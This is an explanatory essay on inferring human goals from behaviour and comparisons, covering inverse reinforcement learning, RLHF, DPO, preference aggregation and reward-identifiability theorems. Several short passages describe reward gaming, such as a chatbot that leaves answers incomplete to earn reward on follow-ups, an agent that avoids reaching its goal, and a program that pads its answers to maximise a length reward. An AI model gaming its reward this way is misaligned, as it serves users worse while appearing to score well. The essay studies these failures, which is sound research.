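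The intended pair probably needs more bits, because it has to specify which of her choices are mistakes and how serious they are. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of human bias would include thousands of such details. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a pair's probability, so a pair that needs 100 more bits than another starts out 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely. Observing behaviour that both pairs predict perfectly can never change that ratio.

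This last step is a conjecture, supported by examples and by the failure of past attempts to derive people's true goals from their behaviour. Someone might yet find a short description of human irrationality, but a preference for short programs would still not distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite, because the second pair in the table is the first with two minus signs added.

### How far normative assumptions help

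Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people probably want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which he cannot learn from observation alone. The obvious one is that people are roughly rational. This rules out the second and fifth pairs, in which the commuter does the worst she can. It leaves the third, because a zero reward fits any policy, and the fourth, because a person who wants to do exactly what she does is perfectly rational.

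The observer can remove these two by assuming that she cares about something and that her reward depends only on a few features, such as time, traffic and scenery. The taxi researchers made a similar assumption about drivers. He still needs an assumption about her beliefs, because she may think the short road is closed. Asking her would help in practice, but her answers are behaviour too, and treating them as sincere and well informed is another normative assumption.

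Looking inside a person's head does not avoid this problem, because brain activity also has to be interpreted. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob bets very confidently, and Alice calls, meaning she stays in and compares hands. If she wants money, she has probably worked out from the cards that she will win. If she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, she has probably judged from his confidence that he holds the winning pair. Her call fits both goals, though they are opposites here. Someone who could read her calculations could tell which goal she has, but would first have to know which brain activity represents the cards and which represents Bob's confidence.

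People's assumptions about one another's goals vary more than everyday agreement suggests. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known choice between lotteries, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. A designer who builds in ordinary judgements of rationality still has to decide whose judgements to use, and whether to take them before or after people hear the argument.

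### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to make as few assumptions as possible. They trained a neural network as a planner, which learned from examples how a person turns rewards into actions, and then searched for the rewards that would make it reproduce the person's behaviour.

Both versions of the method assume that the person plans the same way in similar tasks. The first also assumes that the observer knows what she wants in some tasks, and learns her planner from those. The second instead assumes that she is close to optimal, so it trains the planner network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit her behaviour.

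The test used simulated demonstrators on random grids of 196 squares, seven of which had rewards or penalties. One demonstrator was optimal. The others were naive or sophisticated about temptation, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each also had a noisy version that followed the logit rule. The scores show how much of the highest possible reward a robot earned when it planned with the inferred rewards. These are averages of the published figures over the six demonstrators in each group:

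| Method | Demonstrators without noise | Noisy demonstrators | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes an optimal demonstrator | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assumes random noise only | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network, learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, learns the planner, starting from optimal | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planning, assumes a near-optimal demonstrator | 96% | 48% | 72% |

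Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, but most of the advantage came from handling noise correctly. Without noise, both learned planners scored 87%, while exact planning scored 96% despite ignoring the biases of five of the six demonstrators. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using a network that plans only approximately was much larger than the gain from learning the biases. Mistakes may also have had little effect on the scores, because a robot can do well in this task just by finding the best square and staying there.

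The assumption of near-optimality was essential. When the second version started from an untrained network instead of an optimal planner, its average score fell from 86% to about 3%. We would expect this drop from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because without that starting point nothing favours a reward over its negative.

The assumptions are also hard to satisfy outside a simulation. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An observer could learn how badly she underestimates from other tasks, but only if he already knows her goals in those tasks and she misjudges them in the same way. Shah and colleagues accept that people probably have different biases in different tasks. As a compromise, they suggest that designers build in the biases psychologists already know about and learn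 the rest from data.

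## Learning rewards from comparisons, 2017 to 2026

An observer can infer a goal from behaviour only if someone can do the task. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip in the body of a one-legged robot, but most people can watch two attempts and say which was better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained programs on such judgements in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They asked for comparisons instead of scores because they found that people compare much more consistently than they score. Consistency alone is limited evidence that comparisons capture what people want, because a researcher who collected only choices would have missed Lichtenstein and Slovic's preference reversals, in which people chose one bet but put a higher price on the other.

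### Scores from pairs

The statistical model behind these comparisons is much older. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that each thing a person judges makes an impression that varies from moment to moment along a bell curve, and that she picks whichever makes the stronger impression at the time. The closer two things are, the more often her answer changes, so the frequencies show how far apart they are. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry used a simpler formula. Writing r for the score of each option, it is

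P(a preferred to b) = e^(r(a)) / (e^(r(a)) + e^(r(b))) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

This is the logit choice rule for two options. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the rule for any number of options from the single axiom that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. McFadden later derived it from Gumbel taste shocks.

The two formulas hardly differ in practice. Suppose people prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C two thirds of the time. Bradley and Terry's model multiplies the odds of 3 to 1 and 2 to 1, which predicts that people prefer A to C 86% of the time. Thurstone's model predicts 87% if impressions of all three options vary equally. If people preferred C to A instead, no set of scores would fit all three preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that such cycles occur when different qualities decide different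 comparisons.

Christiano and colleagues applied the formula to one- or two-second video clips of a program's behaviour, scoring each clip by the sum of the rewards at each step. While the program practised, people compared pairs of its clips, a neural network learned rewards from their answers, and the program trained on those rewards. The researchers also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is far better.

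With 700 comparisons, each taking a person three to five seconds, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. The method did better than ordinary training on one driving game but never passed the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Teaching the backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

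The timing of the comparisons mattered too. When the researchers collected them all at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. The network had learned only part of the goal from the early clips, and the program then moved into situations those clips did not cover.

### Training a language model with and without a reward

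Developers adapted this method to language models under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual steps:

1. Train a language model on good examples of the task. The result is the reference model, π_ref.
2. Have it write pairs of answers to many prompts, ask people which answer in each pair is better, and fit a reward r(x,y) for answer y to prompt x with Bradley and Terry's formula. The reward model is often a copy of the language model with a last layer that outputs one number.
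3. Train the language model π to make the average of r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] as large as possible.

The second term in step 3 is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and β sets its size. The penalty keeps the model's answers close to the kind that people compared, where the reward is most reliable. If the reference model gave every answer the same probability, the penalty would be a constant minus β times the entropy, so the model would maximise reward plus an entropy bonus, as Ziebart's agent does.

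Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model. Take a single prompt, and define

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers. Taking logs gives

r(y) = β log[π\*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

Substituting this for r in step 3 turns the quantity to maximise into

β log Z − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π\*(y)].

The sum is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. Nobody can calculate Z for a real language model, because that would mean adding up every possible answer. But a comparison depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and log Z cancels:

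P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β log[π\*(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)] − β log[π\*(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)] ).

A developer can therefore adjust the language model itself until this formula makes people's recorded choices as probable as possible, a method called *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). Stefano Ermon, one of its inventors, had earlier connected econometric choice models with inverse reinforcement learning in the study of Ethiopian herders.

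Suppose the reference model gives answer A 10% of the time and answer B 30%, and people prefer A to B in 80% of comparisons, or odds of 4:1. With β at 1, training multiplies the model's odds of A against B by 4, from 1:3 to 4:3. With β at 0.5, it multiplies them by 16. A small β can therefore make the model almost always choose an answer that only a moderate majority of judges prefer.

In a test of summarizing forum posts, GPT-4 judged the DPO model's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained by reinforcement learning. The models had at most 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 was an imperfect judge because it rated long and repetitive summaries more highly than people did until the researchers prompted it to consider concision.

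### A different zero for every prompt

Let f be any function of the prompt, and add f(x) to the reward of every answer to x. Then

σ( [r(x,y₁) + f(x)] − [r(x,y₂) + f(x)] ) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ),

so every comparison keeps the same probability. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, the reward's zero level is arbitrary for each prompt. If a model's answer to a medical question has a reward of 5 and its poem has a reward of 2, this does not mean that the medical answer is better.

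Rafailov and colleagues prove that the ambiguity is harmless in step 3, because the best policy for a prompt depends only on how its answers compare with one another. It can be harmful over a whole conversation, where each answer affects what the user writes next. Suppose f adds 10 to every answer to a follow-up question. A chatbot trained to maximise its total reward could then gain by leaving its first answer incomplete, so that the user has to ask again. Comparing answers to the same prompt could never expose the mistake. The economist who normalised the market trader's rewards had the same problem, because that trader's actions also led to different states.

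*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an even simpler case. An agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 points to every step doesn't change how clips of equal length compare, but the agent now gains 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the goal. Christiano and colleagues had avoided this problem by removing variable-length episodes.

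### Red buses, blue buses and paraphrases

Luce's axiom has a well-known weakness. Suppose a commuter drives on half her mornings and takes a red bus on the others. The bus company then adds an otherwise identical blue bus.

| | Car | Red bus | Blue bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 50% | – |
| After, by Luce's axiom | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After, if she ignores colour | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The axiom, also known as *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, keeps the odds between the car and the red bus at 1 to 1, so the new bus takes riders equally from both. In terms of taste shocks, it assumes that her reasons for wanting a red bus this morning are unrelated to how she feels about a blue one.

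The same answer can be worded in many ways. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows that this does little harm to a reward model that assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) when people compare two answers at a time, but can reverse the model's ranking when they pick the best of several. Suppose 60% of people want one kind of answer and 40% want another. In a two-way comparison, the first kind wins by 60 to 40 and gets the higher reward. If people instead choose from two versions of the first kind and one of the second, and those who want the first kind split evenly, the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. The model then gives the highest reward to the second kind, which most people like less.

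Xu and colleagues tested this with the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones, and simulated judges chose an informative answer about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs of answers picked the preferred answer in about 70% of tests, but one trained on sets of one short answer and three informative ones did worse than guessing. This fits the judges' preferences, because three informative answers sharing 70% of the choices get about 23% each, less than the short answer's 30%.

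Splitting each choice into pairs, with the chosen answer beating each of the others, would not fix the data. In 100 choices, the short answer would win 30 × 3 = 90 pairs against informative answers and lose only 70. Asking judges for a full ranking would help, because 70% of them would place all three informative answers above the short one.

Some methods fail even with pairs because they use the probability of an exact wording as its reward. Suppose the majority's idea has 10 wordings, the minority's has 100, and each majority wording beats each minority wording in 60% of comparisons. A model that fits these comparisons will express the majority's idea only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long answers, since there are more ways to word them.

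### Do people judge outcomes or decisions?

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people prefer the clip with more reward in it. Knox and colleagues thought this implausible. Suppose every step has a reward of −1 and two clips each last two steps, one heading towards the goal and the other away from it. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the assumption implies that people would choose each equally often, though most people would prefer the first. Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead judge a clip by its *regret*, meaning how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best possible ones. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4.

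Fifty people who had learned to play a delivery game made 1,812 comparisons. The data exclude anyone who preferred running into a sheep. The regret model gave people's actual answers a geometric mean probability of 57%, compared with 54% for the sum of rewards and 50% for random guessing. The difference is small, but rewards inferred with the regret model also led to good driving from fewer comparisons.

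The data show that people care about where a clip leaves the agent as well as what happens in it. They do not quite show that people judge decisions, because moves in the delivery game were deterministic, which makes regret the same as the loss in the agent's prospects between the start and end of the clip. To separate the two, researchers would need cases involving luck, such as a foolish purchase of a lottery ticket that wins.

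This makes the success of the older formula puzzling. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. If people judge by regret, a program that fits rewards to their answers is estimating each action's *advantage*, its value minus the value of the best action in that state. The advantage is the true reward after potential shaping, so it leads to the same best policy but already includes the judge's view of what will happen later. If a bridge on the best route closes, the learned reward will still give driving towards it the highest score.

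Both readings lead to the same program for language models because developers usually treat each answer as a one-step task. The regret reading at least explains why ignoring later turns might be reasonable, since the judges may already have considered them.

People can also change how they judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, got people to follow either model closely by showing them the relevant totals or by training them. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker effects, significant for some models and settings but not others. The researchers meant to change how people expressed their goals without changing the goals themselves. These methods are useful to a developer who knows which model the algorithm assumes. The results also mean that, as Slovic's work on constructed preferences would suggest,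 answers to one wording are not a neutral measurement.

### One reward for many people

So far the judges might as well have been one person. In practice, developers pool answers from many people and fit a single reward. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from poorer families. Suppose there are 80 richer students and 20 poorer ones, with these utilities:

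| Answer | Each richer student | Each poorer student | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the grant | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Leaves it out | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

Mentioning the grant is better on average, but 80% of students choose the answer that leaves it out, so the fitted reward is higher for that answer by log 4, or about 1.4. Each student's choice counts equally, however much the grant matters to her. Random variation in people's choices would reveal some of the difference in how strongly they prefer one answer. If each student followed the logit rule, only 73% of the richer students would choose to leave the grant out, while almost every poorer student would choose to include it. Even then, 58% of all students would choose to leave it out.

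With more than two answers, the result need not even follow the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average share of people who prefer an answer to each of the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair equally common, and no restriction on the scores. The reason is short. At the best fit, the model's predicted win rate for each answer, averaged over its opponents, equals the observed one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores and the observed win rates rank the answers in the same order. (A small penalty on large scores, which the theorem includes, does not change that order.)

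Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although most people prefer A. That may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks B last. But if C were not in the data, A would win. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports this kind of reversal in simulations, where adding a third option switched an RLHF policy almost completely from one of the original two to the other. Developers decide which answers people compare, so they could accidentally change the winner by including more bad answers. Judges who prefer A could also make it win by pretending to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 40%.

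Pooling is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that training ranks answers by average utility if the hidden differences act like independent noise of the same kind for every answer. The grant example breaks that condition because one answer matters enormously to a few people.

The same problem arises when developers mix two instructions. In one public dataset, some judges chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained separate reward models on each part and on the mixture, then checked how often each model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards. The rates were 52% for the model trained on the helpful part, 4% for the harmless part and 25% for the mixture. They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. Ranking answers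 by the low end of that range cut the rate to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. DPO alone would not help because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, it contains no theory of whose preferences count.

### What could be learned by asking each person more

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that nobody can recover average utility when each person makes only one comparison. Single comparisons can also fail to show how many people like an answer best. In one town, half the people rank three answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. In another, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Every comparison splits 50–50 in both towns, but B is nobody's favourite in the first and the favourite of half the people in the second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*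 reports a general result of this kind, that pairwise choices cannot identify hidden types of judge and that doing so requires rankings of three or more answers.

Asking each person to make both comparisons would also distinguish the towns. In the first, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, and in the second nobody does. If people answer with logit noise, repeating one question can reveal how strong a preference is. But strong preferences are hard to measure this way, because a poorer student with a utility difference of 10 would choose the option they like less only about once in 22,000 tries.

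*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes timing people's answers instead, because people usually decide faster when they care more. The method assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before answering. If they don't, a careful person who answers slowly could be mistaken for someone who hardly cares. Comparing people by logit noise has the same weakness, since it treats someone who chooses consistently as having more at stake. Von Neumann and Morgenstern left the scale of each person's utility arbitrary, so choices alone cannot justify comparing one student's 10 with another's 1.

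Comparisons also don't show why someone preferred an answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a judge may choose a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or a confident one that is wrong. If the better answers in the data also tend to be longer, a reward for quality and a reward for length may fit the comparisons equally well. A program that maximises the reward for length will pad its answers. To find out whether length affected the choices, a developer could show people two versions of an answer that differ only in length.

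### Are preferences the right target?

Some critics think that AI should not aim to satisfy preferences, so better data would not answer their objection. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that a single number cannot represent values that have no common scale. They also deny that a rational agent must maximise expected utility. In their view, an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

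The objection about scales can be tested. Suppose a woman cannot say whether a blunt, honest answer is better than a kind, vague one, and picks at random. Bradley and Terry's model gives the two equal scores. Someone then corrects a spelling mistake in the blunt answer, and she prefers the corrected version to the original 90% of the time. The model predicts that she will also prefer it to the kind answer 90% of the time. But if she was torn between honesty and kindness, she will still be torn after the correction. Christiano and colleagues let people say that they could not compare two clips, but left those responses out of the data.

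A defender of comparisons can reply that the method does not require people to report their own tastes. The judges who picked the less harmful answer were applying a standard, and a developer could also ask which answer a good doctor would give. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that developers mix such judgements with overall preferences, and the 25% failure rate of the mixed reward model supports them. But that is a reason to keep the judgements separate rather than to stop collecting them. Russell had already treated many of their other objections, including changing preferences and conflicts between people, as problems to solve within a preference-based approach. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present the paper as a broad research agenda, not a decisive argument for any one claim.

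Their proposal does change what happens when people disagree. If the students had to agree on a standard for the admissions chatbot, the poorer ones could refuse any rule that left out the grant, and the richer ones would lose little by giving way. But negotiation can end in deadlock, and some groups can take part more easily than others. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, largely agrees with the critique but warns that participatory methods leave the communities concerned to do the work of stating values. The results could then depend on which communities have the institutions to do it.

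## Theorems on identifying rewards, 2021 to 2026

In 2021 AI researchers returned to the question of how much unlimited data of a given kind can reveal about a reward, which economists had studied for decades. Cao and colleagues first proved that the policy of an agent with an entropy bonus determines its reward except for one number per state. They remarked that Magnac and Thesmar had a similar result with "a different randomization of strategies". Because an entropy bonus and Gumbel taste shocks are equivalent, this part of the paper restates what economists already knew. The new part concerns an observer who sees behavior under the same reward in more than one setting.

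### One reward, two environments

Suppose an observer knows how a person behaves in two environments. They differ in the discount factor or in where actions lead, but her reward is the same in both. Now suppose two rewards both fit everything he has seen. Since both fit the first environment, they differ by w(s) − γE[w(s′)] for some function w of the state. Since both also fit the second, whose discount factor is γ̃ and whose averages are Ẽ, they differ by w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)] for some function w̃. Therefore

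w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)] for every state and action.

Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments *value-distinguishing* if this equation forces w or w̃ to be constant. The two rewards then differ only by a constant, which does not change any choice.

In the econometric example, the market trader's coin flips fit two different rewards when the discount factor is 0.9. The table shows how often she would sell a stall she owns under each reward, in that setting and in two others.

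| | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.5 | Discount factor 0.9, transfers void |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall worth nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Stall earns 1, sells for 10, costs 9 | 50% | 98% | 99.99% |

Seeing her with a discount factor of 0.5, or after the legal problem, would settle the question. To check the condition for the change in discount factor, let d be the value of w with a stall minus its value without one, and let d̃ be the same difference for w̃. Subtracting the equations for the two states gives (1 − γ)d = (1 − γ̃)d̃ for staying and (1 + γ)d = (1 + γ̃)d̃ for switching. If γ and γ̃ differ, only d = d̃ = 0 satisfies both, so w and w̃ are constant.

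The condition fails for a woman who decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. Her decision has no effect on tomorrow's weather, so both sides of the equation depend only on today's weather, and every w has a matching w̃. An observer could watch her in a wet climate and a dry one without learning whether she enjoys sunshine, which he would need to know before advising her where to live.

The theorem requires the reward to stay the same while something else changes by a known amount. Two people with identical tastes and different, known discount factors would be hard to find. Observing one person before and after a change of rules is more realistic, but the observer has to assume, as Lucas's followers did, that the new rules did not change her tastes.

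Cao and colleagues also warn that the equations can be badly conditioned, so that small errors in the data cause large errors in the answer. Suppose the stall is worth nothing to the trader, and with a discount factor of 0.9 she keeps it in 50% of months, but a short record shows 55%. The stall's worth under the best-fitting reward is then 0.24 if the observer's other data come from a discount factor of 0.5, but 9.6 if they come from a discount factor of 0.89. An analyst can detect this problem by calculating the system's singular values, which measure how strongly the equations respond to changes in different directions. One is always zero, because constants always solve the equations. If the largest is many times the second smallest, the answer will be unreliable.

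### Deadlines and cycles

A deadline can let us identify an agent's rewards without a second environment. In the trader's last month, her choice depends only on immediate rewards because nothing follows it. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studied agents who maximise reward plus entropy over a fixed number of steps, in environments where each action's outcome is certain. As in the taxi model, a journey's probability is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The relative frequencies of two journeys from the same start therefore give the difference between their total rewards.

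Suppose the trader owns a stall, has two months left and does not discount future rewards. Let k, s, n and b be her rewards for keeping a stall, selling it, doing without one and buying one.

| Journeys compared | Difference in total reward |
|---|---|
| Keep then keep, keep then sell | k − s |
| Sell then do without, sell then buy | n − b |
| Keep then keep, sell then do without | 2k − s − n |

Subtracting k − s from the last difference leaves k − n, so the observer knows all four rewards up to a constant.

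An observer could not recover a trader's reward if she had to alternate between buying and selling every month and could choose only between a quick deal and a careful one. Adding 1 to the reward for every sale and subtracting 1 from the reward for every purchase would change the total reward equally for all sequences of the same length from the same starting point. Kim and colleagues prove that such cycles are the only obstacle if every combination of state and action can eventually lead to every other. Given a long enough horizon, an observer can then recover the reward if and only if the lengths of the possible round trips have no common factor above 1. One state where the agent can stay still is enough, because it allows a round trip of one step. They advise neuroscientists studying what a mouse values in a maze of cheese and traps to allow the mouse to stay where it is.

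Cao and colleagues extended the result to environments with chance events, if the actions available in each state have sufficiently varied effects. They also allowed a reward for the final state, as long as the observer knows it. A mouse that expects to be back in the maze tomorrow would violate this assumption unless the observer knew what it expected. The water tank with a deadline had the same weakness.

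They also re-examined adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and found the published conditions for recovering a state-only reward unclear about the role of actions and, on some readings, insufficient. For example, the behaviour of an agent with only one available action reveals nothing about its reward. Their corrected conditions also exclude environments in which one group of states always leads to a second group that can be reached only from the first, because shifting reward between the groups would not change behaviour.

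Kim and colleagues wrote that little was known about which problems have identifiable rewards, and that nobody in their field had studied the question formally. But in their review of related work, they described economists' "rich body of work" on an equivalent problem, which they said was not widely known among AI researchers. One of the four authors, Stefano Ermon, had studied the Ethiopian herders.

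### When ambiguity does no harm

An observer doesn't always need to remove the ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each kind of data as a function f that turns a reward into what an observer would see with unlimited data. They treat each use of a reward as another function g, such as the best policy for a machine. The data are good enough for that use if

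f(r) = f(r′) always implies g(r) = g(r′).

Rewards that fit the same data may differ by potential shaping. They may also differ by what Skalse and colleagues call *redistribution*, which changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but not their average. For example, a raffle ticket with a 10% chance of a reward of 10 is equivalent to a ticket that always gives 1.

| Unlimited data on | Rewards the data cannot separate | Enough to rank all policies in the same environment? |
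|---|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal behaviour | All that make the same actions best | No |
| Noisy behaviour that follows the logit rule or maximises causal entropy | Those that differ by shaping or redistribution | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole journeys | Those that differ by shaping with an equal potential at every starting point, or in steps that nobody can reach | Yes |

Noisy behaviour reveals more about rewards than perfect behaviour because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The last row assumes that judges also compare journeys with different starting points. Judges of language models usually compare only responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt would not change their comparisons.

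The ambiguity becomes harmful when the environment changes. If the chance of winning the raffle rises to 50%, the first ticket is worth 5 and the second is still worth 1. Nobody could tell from the old raffle's data which reward was right.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues had asked the same kind of question about economic policy. In their case f gives the observed choice probabilities and g gives behaviour after a particular policy change, and the data are enough to predict behaviour after some changes but not others. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a stronger guarantee that covers every possible change in where actions lead or in the discount factor, and showed that none of the standard models provides one. The results are compatible, but the economists' version is more useful to someone who knows which change is coming.

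The uses also differ. An economist predicting how often a commuter will change roads after a toll needs to know how strong the commuter's preferences are relative to her taste shocks, but a machine that only has to find the best road for her doesn't need to know this.

### The wrong model of the person

All these theorems assume that the observer knows how the person turns rewards into choices. Skalse and Abate used the same framework to study what happens when that assumption is false. They call a model robust to an error if every reward the observer could infer despite the error is equivalent to the true one.

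| The observer assumes that she | Errors that still give the right best policy | Errors that still give the right ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses optimally | None | None |
| Follows the logit rule, with values that assume optimal choices later | Any, if she takes the best action most often and every action sometimes | A wrong noise level |
| Maximises reward plus causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

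The middle row is quite favourable because her mistakes can follow any pattern as long as the best action remains her most common one. But this condition excludes someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, and temptation is one of the main reasons for wanting a better model.

None of the three models is robust to errors in the discount factor or in the assumed results of actions. In 2022, Skalse and Abate could determine only whether an inferred reward was exactly equivalent to the true one, and they supposed that a small error would lead to a similar reward. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that this is not guaranteed.

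They measured the error with a distance that ignores harmless differences. To compute it, they took the smallest of all the rewards that differ from a given one only by shaping or redistribution, scaled it to length 1, did the same for the other reward, and halved the distance between the two results. At 0 the two rewards rank all policies the same way, at 0.5 they are almost unrelated, and at 1 they rank all policies in opposite ways. Unless actions have no effect on the next state, an observer who allows every possible reward and gets the discount factor even slightly wrong may infer a reward at a distance of at least 0.5 from the true one.

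The trader's case shows why. Suppose she is indifferent to owning a stall and has a discount factor of 0.9, but the observer believes it is 0.89. Under his assumption, her coin flips fit a stall that earns 0.11M a month, sells for M and costs 0.89M, for any number M. He then builds a machine to trade for her, using her true discount factor. The machine values a stall kept forever at 0.11M/0.1, or 1.1M, so it buys one and never sells. Buying actually gains her nothing, but the machine calculates a gain of 1 when M is 10 and 100 when M is 1,000.

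The huge values of M contribute as much to the damage as the mistake does. Someone who knew that market stalls sell for about 10 would make only a small error. For this reason, Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible rewards, although this helps only if the true reward is still among them.

They also proved that arbitrarily similar policies can come from rewards with opposite rankings. For example, a commuter who takes the short road on 50.1% of mornings has the opposite preference from one who takes it on 49.9%, and no realistic record could tell them apart. This is less worrying if a commuter's choices are nearly even because she hardly cares, since picking the wrong road then does her little harm. Their measure of distance between rewards scales every reward to the same length, so this mistake counts as much as reversing a strong preference. The result is more worrying if she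 cares a great deal but chooses almost at random for some other reason, such as being unable to tell the roads apart.

### A more favourable bound

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, although they also constructed a worst case. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they described a person whose behaviour is as close as one likes to the assumed model but whose reward is very far from the inferred one. This person overvalues tiny regions around exactly the actions in the data, and Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist.

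They then assumed that the data single out one list of reward parameters θ, and that behaviour is *strongly log-concave* in θ. Roughly, this means that increasing the reward for chocolate never makes someone who already prefers it switch to vanilla. Under these assumptions,

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D,

where c measures how strongly log-concave the behaviour is. D is the average divergence between the person's choices and the model's predictions, in the states she visits. If D falls by half, so does the limit on the error. They also showed that D is at most proportional to a mistake in the discount factor or in the person's map.

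The bound can still be very loose. In Hong and colleagues' grid experiments, with five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a true discount factor of 0.98, assuming a discount factor of 0.97 gives an upper limit of 500 on D and therefore 1,000/c on the squared error. The squared error could not exceed 4 there anyway, so the bound is informative only if c is above 250. Log-concavity can also fail in simple cases, such as their example of a nine-square grid in which going up is best when the parameter is low or high but not in between.

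### Experiments with wrong models

Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging than the formula. On three grids of 32 squares, simulated people headed for a goal worth 3 or stopped at a nearer square worth 1, and 30% of moves went in the wrong direction. Some underestimated that risk, while others cared too little about the future. An observer inferred the value of the goal by assuming they behaved optimally apart from some noise. The observer's error grew less than proportionally with the divergence between this model and their actual behaviour.

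Ten real people then played a spacecraft-landing game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching a pad off to one side. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate them, mixed its choices in varying proportions with those of a near-optimal player, and used the mixture as the observer's model. The more the model resembled the real players, the better the observer inferred where they were trying to land. But the mixtures were built partly from an imitation of the players themselves. Researchers improving a theory of human behaviour have no such imitation to work from, and correcting one bias while missing another might not improve the inference.

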